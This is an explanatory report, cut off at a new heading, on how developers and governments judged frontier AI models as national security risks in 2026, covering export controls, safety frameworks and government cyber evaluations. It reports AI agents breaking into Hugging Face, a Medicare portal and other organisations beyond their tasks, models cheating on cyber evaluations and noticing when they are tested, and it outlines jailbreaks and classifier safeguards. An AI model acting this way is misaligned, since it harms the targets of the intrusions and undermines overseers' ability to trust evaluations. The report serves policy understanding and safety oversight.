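# Who Decides When an AI System Is a National Security Risk

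## What has to be decided, and who can decide it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable yet built. People use frontier models to write software, draft documents and do research. Some also have dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. Governments treat these capabilities as national security risks, so somebody has to decide when a model is too dangerous to release or to leave running.

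In the United States, the companies that build AI models share the decision about whether a system is a national security risk with a small federal testing centre, an intelligence agency, the Commerce Department, the White House, Congress and the courts. In June 2026 the government applied export controls, which bar companies from supplying technology to foreigners without a licence, to two models from the developer Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off worldwide. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this was the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

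### Why the question became urgent in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The reason was the model's skill at breaking into software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had in a few weeks found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another, 16 years old, was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete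 control of the machine.

These are a developer's claims about its own product. Anthropic says the software's maintainers have patched all three of those flaws, which outsiders can check. For many of the others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that lets it prove later what it knew at the time, and promised to release the details once a fix was in place.

Whatever the exact count, the worry is that a model skilled at finding serious flaws makes it easy for everyone with access to the model to find them. Such flaws often survive for years because very few people have that skill. Defenders need the same skill, because they can repair a flaw if they find it first. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview to trusted partners, organisations that may use a model before any general release. They included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations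 that build or maintain critical software.

Anthropic had been talking to US officials about the model, but Anthropic itself decided to hold it back. It had measured the model, found its existing safeguards inadequate for a public release and picked the partners. Two months later the government made a decision about Anthropic's next models that the company disagreed with.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and open weights

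A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how customers use it, and cut off those who misuse it. The developer can also add a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

Safeguards can make two different products out of one model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small number of partners for defensive work. Measuring what the underlying model can do is therefore not enough to establish how dangerous Fable 5 is.

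Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and let harmful ones through. A request to find the flaws in a program can be worded identically whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief. Anthropic therefore sets the classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this the safety margin, and says that it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, even though this annoys legitimate users.

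A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It is narrow if it unlocks one behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, an official learns very little from the discovery of a jailbreak until someone has worked out how much it unlocks, and for whom.

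All of this assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. A developer gives up that control by releasing an open-weight model, which means publishing its parameters (the numbers set by training) so that anyone can run or alter it and nobody can recall it. Fable 5 is not open-weight. Customers reach it through services that Anthropic and its cloud partners run, so Anthropic could disable it for everyone on the day the order came. If Anthropic had published the parameters, people with copies could have kept running the model and removed its safeguards. Any decision to block an open-weight model therefore has to be made before its release.

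### Five decisions in one

The statement "this model is a national security risk" sounds like a single finding. It contains at least five decisions:

1. Measuring capability: what can the model do when no safeguard holds it back?
2. Judging safeguards: how much of that ability can a hostile user actually reach?
3. Setting the threshold: what level of dangerous capability calls for extra protection or restriction?
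4. Choosing the remedy: what should happen to a model above that level?
5. Reviewing the decision: who checks the earlier answers afterwards, and who can reverse them?

In a hypothetical case, a developer and a security agency test a new model together on 200 programs, with the safeguards off. The model finds flaws in 120 of them and writes working attacks on 15. Both parties accept these results, so they agree about what the model can do.

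They then switch the safeguards on, and the classifier blocks 99 out of 100 harmful requests, which pleases the developer. The agency points out that attackers can try again. If each request has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who sends 100 has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. The developer replies that its monitoring would shut the account long before the hundredth attempt, and that one answer is far from enough for a working attack. Both reason correctly from the same figure, but they disagree about how persistent and skilled the attacker will be, which the test did not measure.

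The developer and the agency also disagree about the threshold. The developer compares its model with what people can already get elsewhere, and argues that if older models find most of the same flaws, the new one adds little danger. The agency looks at the total risk, and considers a tool that finds flaws in 120 out of 200 programs dangerous even if others sell something similar. Under the developer's approach, a slightly stronger model always looks acceptable beside the last one, so many small increases can add up to a large one. The agency's approach would also fail many models already on sale, and stopping only the newest would achieve little. Choosing between the approaches means deciding how much risk to accept and what to compare it with, which more testing will not settle.

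Even if the developer accepts the agency's threshold, it may want to keep selling the model while it retrains the classifier, while the agency wants the model withdrawn or limited to trusted partners. Withdrawal protects better against attackers, but it also takes the tool away from people who were using it to repair their software. Once the agency acts, the developer will want written reasons and someone independent to appeal to. The agency may reply that its reasons are secret because publishing them would show attackers what to try.

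The real dispute of June 2026 ran along similar lines, at least according to Anthropic, the only party that has described it at length. The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws, which concerns the threshold, and that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, which concerns the remedy. It did not claim that its safeguards were perfect. It also objected to the procedure, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The government's reasoning is much harder to reconstruct. Anthropic says the letter it received gave no specific details of the concern, so it is unclear whether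 officials had less confidence in the safeguards than Anthropic did, set a stricter threshold, or preferred to act first and investigate afterwards.

### Who knows what, and who can compel whom

The people who know most about a model are mostly not the people who can force a decision about it.

Developers know the most about their own models because they have the models themselves, the results of their own tests and records of how customers use them. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. A developer can withhold, restrict or switch off its own model, but it has no power over anyone else's.

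The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the government. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure capability separately from the safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI's testing agreements with the companies give it no power to stop a release. It is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

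In late September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new term covers the same technologies, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, but researchers already used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability. The rest of this report uses the older name, CAISI.

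The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has knowledge about cyberattacks that it will not publish. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) created a voluntary review of AI models before release. Under the order, the NSA's director sets a classified threshold of cyber capability, and a model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not let the NSA force a developer to hand over a model.

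The Commerce Department can compel companies through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls and can write to a single company to say that a particular product now needs a licence. Lawyers call these "is informed" letters, and a law firm's analysis on Mondaq describes them as an increasingly common tool. The department also learns about models from CAISI and from the developers themselves, so one secretary oversees much of the government's testing knowledge and its quickest means of stopping a model. Anthropic, however, attributes the June order to the Amazon report and does not mention any CAISI test that prompted it.

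The White House directs the agencies and can ask them for what they know, including classified findings. But to bind a private company, the president needs a legal power, usually one that Congress has already granted, such as export control. Much of what the White House does with developers is persuasion. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new AI task force (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, began a 120-day term that month by telling developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

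Congress could compel almost any of the others. It can require tests by law, create a licensing system, fund CAISI properly or take powers away from an agency. But it has little first-hand knowledge. In August, the Associated Press reports, Congress was asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its findings. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Congress's own researchers at the Congressional Research Service, presents lawmakers with a choice between keeping the voluntary approach and requiring tests before release. A bill would need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, puts the Democrats at 56 senators and at least 250 representatives after the November elections. Even if all of them voted together,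 overriding a veto would also take 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republicans in the House.

Courts can strike down an agency's order, but they come last because they act only when somebody sues, and they rely on what the parties tell them. Anthropic chose not to challenge the June controls, but according to the analysis on Mondaq, they were challenged in court by Legion, a legal technology company whose staff in Canada lost access. The controls lasted 18 days, so only an emergency ruling could have made a difference while they were in force. Anthropic was already in litigation over a separate Pentagon finding, the supply-chain-risk designation, which marks a supplier as a danger to government systems and restricts its use in government work.

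### From April to December 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to selected partners.
- 2 June: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 12 June: three days after Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government applies export controls to both, and Anthropic suspends them for all users.
- 30 June: the government lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns to the public the next day.
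- 3 August: the White House declares the voluntary review framework final without disclosing the document, as Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported; it was still unpublished when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote about it on 13 October.
- 3 December: six companies that have signed a voluntary accord with the White House agree to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

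## How developers judge their own models

Almost every judgement about a frontier model starts inside the company that built it. Staff test the model and compare the results with the company's own thresholds for dangerous capability. They choose safeguards to match, and executives approve the release. The company then publishes a system card, which describes the tests and their results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each set out this process in a safety framework, and all three have rewritten theirs since the start of 2025.

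### Tests and thresholds

A common test of cyber capability is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later.

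A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will probably fail if testers run it once, but it has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. In the published history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its earlier tests left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason in writing before it answers. The company thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

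As models get stronger, developers find it harder to rule out dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Models can also notice that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one limit of its analysis that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

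Staff then compare the results with the written thresholds. The table lists the main thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyber | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2: replaces scarce world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could design and use a novel weapon as harmful as Covid-19 or worse. | No threshold | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
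| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a human. | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal. | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group |
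| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Gives people with low or medium resources enough help to add to expected harm on a severe scale. | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale. | A corporate governance body |

The companies define the biological thresholds by how much a model adds to what people could do without it, so the result depends on which tools those people are assumed to have. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's CB-2 baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If each model were compared only with the one before it, small increases could add up without any model crossing the threshold, and a fixed date prevents this. But the comparison gets harder every year, because testers have to work out what people could have done with tools that hardly anyone still uses.

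The cyber definitions differ more. OpenAI's Critical level roughly requires that a model build a working attack on a well-defended system, which a tester can check. Google's definition depends on expected harm, which a test cannot observe, so its staff also have to estimate who would use the model and what they would attack. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High cyber threshold in OpenAI's 2025 framework vague and points out that a model could make human hackers far more productive before it automates their work. It also finds it very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would require that its safeguards against misuse work.

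### Safeguards, sign-off and publication

A company can still sell a model that crosses a threshold if it thinks the safeguards are good enough. For CB-1, Anthropic applies what it calls ASL-3 protections, including classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model. For CB-2, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of requests, and says it will tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon.

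The choice of safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. In October 2026 Anthropic merged Project Glasswing, which gave partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, into a scheme with three levels of access for security professionals. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. With the ordinary public safeguards, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With "Defense Access", meant for teams that protect their own systems, four attempts succeeded. With "Red Team Access", meant for authorised testers who simulate attacks, nothing was blocked and 34 attempts succeeded. Ten tasks run by the developer are thin evidence about real attacks, but the underlying model was the same throughout. Anthropic was therefore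 largely deciding how dangerous Opus 5.5 would be when it chose who got which level. Anthropic and the US government together review applicants for the least restricted level, which covers systems such as power grids.

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that is supposed to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the trust have to approve a risk report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies already create. At OpenAI, a committee of the board oversees the executives' decisions and can reverse them. Google is less specific about who approves a release.

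Outsiders can check some of this reasoning when developers publish it, though usually after the decision. Anthropic publishes a system card with a new model and a broader risk report every three to six months, with some passages removed. Its policy requires an outside review only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. Crossing CB-2 would not by itself trigger an outside review, although the trust can ask for one.

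### Three decisions in 2026

Anthropic's leaders used their own judgement when they restricted Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The company's policy had no written cyber threshold, and they could have left the model unrestricted without breaking their own rules. Five days earlier, Anthropic had clarified in the policy that it could pause development whenever it thought fit, even where the policy did not require a pause.

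The partners used the model to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July, according to Anthropic figures reported by Help Net Security. Of these and the flaws Anthropic found by scanning open-source software, more than 33,000 are rated critical or high severity. These numbers are good evidence that defenders gained from early access. The argument for the restriction also depends on how many attacks a general release would have caused, which the numbers don't measure.

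OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra followed a written threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. This standard of proof is cautious because it requires showing that a model is below the threshold.

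Under the 2025 framework, a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited Astra and the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by another of its models as reasons to strengthen the company's monitoring and containment. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework because its models were approaching the Critical level. At the time, OpenAI was deciding how the framework applied to Astra.

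OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cyber on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, first to a limited set of organisations. The general version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full cyber capabilities. Axios described Critical in December 2025 as the level at which a model is unsafe to release publicly. The release makes sense only if the safeguards make the public version acceptable. The Critical rating does not measure how well those safeguards work, because it applies to the underlying model.

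On 28 September, OpenAI halted the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests, and OpenAI stopped the rollout after its researchers raised concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. The danger came from the model's own actions, so even honest customers would have been exposed to it.

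Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September with the CB-1 protections because it found that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. By Anthropic's definitions, this means that without safeguards the model could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education produce a known type of weapon, but could not replace the rare specialists needed for a new one. The distinction between helping a team and replacing its experts is fine, and Anthropic had rewritten it four months before the release.

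### The case for leaving the decision to developers

Developers can act quickly. OpenAI reached a conclusion about Astra and issued a public warning overnight, without waiting for an agency to open a case or establish its legal powers. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview two months before the US issued an order on pre-release model reviews.

Developers also have access that outsiders rarely get. In 2026 Anthropic built an automated system to look for jailbreaks in its biological-weapons classifiers and compared it with the outside researchers it had paid to find them between April and September. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company met its goal of matching or beating those researchers, almost three months early. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but an outside tester would have needed its permission to attempt the comparison.

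A developer may also hold itself to a higher standard than any rule requires. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because their misuse classifiers were not yet good enough, and had limited employees' use of one model while it improved its monitoring. For its next model, Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur), no incident prompted this delay. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches human values), and he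 was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety work.

### Commercial pressure

The executives who approve a release also answer for the company's revenue. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives can make AI's risks more acute. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in what KTVU calls the largest initial public offering on record. By the end of the month, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

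There is evidence that Anthropic has given up money for safety. The technology blog Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's claim that by holding Mythos back from February to June, Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is plausible, but it is Amodei's own estimate. The November delay is weaker evidence, because it affected a training run for a model customers could not yet buy, and Anthropic still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that month, ten days before its listing. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though that may have had little to do with safety, since a major stock index was adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy. Still, investors do not seem to have regarded the six-week delay as a serious loss.

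Outsiders also find it hard to assess a voluntary delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin, and that Anthropic decides when its safeguards are ready. One partial check is that Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The delay was therefore probably real, but the disclosure doesn't show whether the safeguards improved enough to end it.

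### Rules that can change

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, prohibited the company from training or deploying a model above a threshold without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this as an unconditional commitment.

Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research and influence policy. It conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is serious, because a pause by one company does little good if its customers move to a less careful rival. But every developer can make the same argument, and none will stop if they all accept it.

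The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if all its competitors have strong protections and its own are worse. Neither condition is easy to satisfy. Mathur reports Amodei's view that only a few months often separate the leading US companies, so a developer will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI promises to announce the change and keep its own protections stronger.

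Changing a definition attracts less attention than dropping a pledge. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model reached the CB-2 threshold if it could significantly help a team, for example one with moderate resources and expert support, to make weapons far more destructive than Covid-19. On 26 May, Anthropic lowered the required harm to a level comparable with Covid-19, but raised the required capability from helping a team to replacing scarce specialists.

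Two weeks later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Their system card stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed CB-2. Under the older wording, that uplift would have met much of the threshold, though the weapon would also have had to be worse. Anthropic says it changed the wording to more closely match the threat it was worried about, and whether a model can replace an expert may well be a better measure of danger than whether it can help one. But a government relying on the label "CB-2" would have been using one whose meaning changed between February and June.

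Anthropic does at least publish a list of these changes. It released five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and its board has to approve each one. Google has publicized its changes less. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, notes that the April 2026 update was the only version published without a press release.

### When governments find out

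Developers can only report what they know, and in 2026 several were slow to learn what their own models had done. OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible, and it announced this the next day.

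Other companies took longer. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, with some of the break-ins dating back to April. It found them by reviewing 141,000 test runs. On 18 September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, according to KTVU. Both developers had the records all along, but their better access did not lead Anthropic to detect the break-ins quickly or Google to disclose them promptly.

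The longest well-dated gap involved a government's own system. On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. By then OpenAI had warned the public about Astra, rated it Critical and begun to release it, so Australian officials could not take the intrusion into account when judging any of those steps.

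## How government evaluators test models

Developers were slow to tell governments what their models had done in 2026, which is one reason for governments to test models themselves. Government evaluators don't have to sell the product, and they can get help from colleagues who know about weapons and cyberattacks. But unless a model is open-weight, they generally need the developer to hand it over.

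### Access by agreement

The US testing centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists among its duties making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and checking foreign models for hidden backdoors. CAISI later renegotiated the two agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

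Under these agreements, CAISI can test a model before its public release, often with reduced safeguards, and continue testing it afterward. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and NIST says the agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Evaluators may need to compare a model's answers with classified information to judge whether it could help design a weapon.

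CAISI gives its results to the developer, which can fix the weaknesses, and to other parts of the government. The original agreements did not provide for making the results public. CAISI still published some assessments until June 2026, when White House officials told it to stop while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing internally, and some of its work has still come out through partners. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. UK AISI reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models on cyber capability.

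CAISI can't stop a release, demand a model from a company that hasn't signed an agreement, or force a company that has signed to accept a particular test. In May 2026 CNA listed five companies with agreements, and Meta was not among them.

CAISI can test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement because it can download a copy, but by then anyone else can too. CAISI estimated that one such model, the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the leading US models across five fields and that the gap was widening, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. UK AISI, which looked only at cyber capability, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Both may be right, because they measured different things. Still, restricting a closed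 model delays public access to an equivalent only by about the length of the gap, and a four-month delay is much less useful than an eight-month one.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

In a capability test, evaluators try to find the limit of what the underlying model can do. They switch off the safeguards because they could otherwise mistake a refusal for inability. They also give the model suitable tools, plenty of time and several attempts.

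In a safeguard test, evaluators attack the version of the model that customers will get. They reword forbidden requests, split them into harmless-looking parts, or use software to search for a jailbreak. If an attack works, they need to record how long it took, how many other requests the same method unlocks, and whether the answers are still useful. CAISI has experience testing both models and their safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

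Confusing the tests can lead people to overstate or understate the risk. In Anthropic's unrestricted trials of Claude Opus 5.5, 34 attacks succeeded, but none succeeded with the public safeguards on. Quoting only the first result would exaggerate the danger of the public product, while quoting only the second would leave out how much a universal jailbreak could make possible.

DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI and released in October 2026, measures separately how accurately models answer and how often they refuse. Its 600 questions have answers that could serve either good or bad purposes, such as how to synthesise a protein. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 frontier models were typically right half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. Models usually answered even when they had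 identified a question as one that might be dangerous. The researchers expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern. High accuracy combined with few refusals is more worrying than either result alone. But DualChem tests only written answers, and someone would have to carry them out in a laboratory to cause harm.

Open-weight models need a different safeguard test, because whoever downloads one can retrain it. Some developers try to prevent misuse by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October UK AISI reported that this worked well for models that deal with proteins, but might not survive further training by a user.

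### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

UK AISI has published some of the most detailed results of any government evaluator. For its main cyber exercise, "The Last Ones", it built a simulated corporate network where models attempt a 32-step attack, from scouting the network to full takeover. It estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. A model has to move across several machines and can get stuck early, whereas a capture-the-flag exercise can test one skill in isolation.

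Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, it did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation focused on industrial control systems that no model had solved before.

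| Model | Simulation | Attempts completed | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, version reported in April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, version reported in May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, version reported in May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

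The intervals in the last column come from a standard calculation that assumes the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. A model with a true success rate of 7% would complete three or more of ten attempts only about one time in 40. A model with a true rate of 65% would complete three or fewer about as rarely. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with three successes in ten.

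With ranges this wide, the increase from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer version is stronger. GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview both scored three out of ten, but that doesn't establish that they were equally good.

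A single genuine success proves that a model can complete the attack, but proving that it can't is much harder. A model that failed all ten attempts could still have a success rate as high as 31%, and evaluators would need about 120 attempts, all failures, to lower that limit to 3%. A developer that wants to rule out a capability therefore needs far more testing than a critic who wants to demonstrate it.

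Because attackers can try repeatedly, even a 7% success rate would give them about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, but on a real network they often do.

### Missing defenders and moving targets

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated network that had no defenders watching it and lacked security tools that real companies often have. The model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network, so it didn't have to break in. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

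Even modest defences could greatly reduce the success rate. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of triggering an alarm that ended the attack, only about 19% of attacks would get through all the steps unnoticed, and a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. The 5% is invented, and a model that tried to stay hidden might do better. A defender who noticed the first attempt could also fix the vulnerability before the second, so the attacker's ten attempts would no longer be independent.

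The test's limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, makes the models look weaker than they are. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. A well-funded attacker could pay for more. The lack of defenders in the test makes the models look stronger than they are, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

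Test results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, with length measured by how long the tasks take human experts. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well ahead of this trend. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in the set on every attempt, so the set can no longer be used to measure the limit of its ability. UK AISI plans harder simulations with active defenders.

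A model can also change while keeping its name. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that an early internal version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, but that Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners a much stronger version. Some people argued about whether Mythos Preview was exceptional based on tests of a version the partners weren't using. A regulator could make the same mistake by approving a model based on a test of an early version.

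Evaluators also have to check how a model got its score. In July UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer in a way the testers didn't intend may look better at the task than it is, although finding such a workaround can itself be a worrying skill. Three months earlier, the institute had put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment, where it identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the human operators was. An agent that can learn this much about its surroundings may also realise that it is being tested.

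### Novices in a biology laboratory

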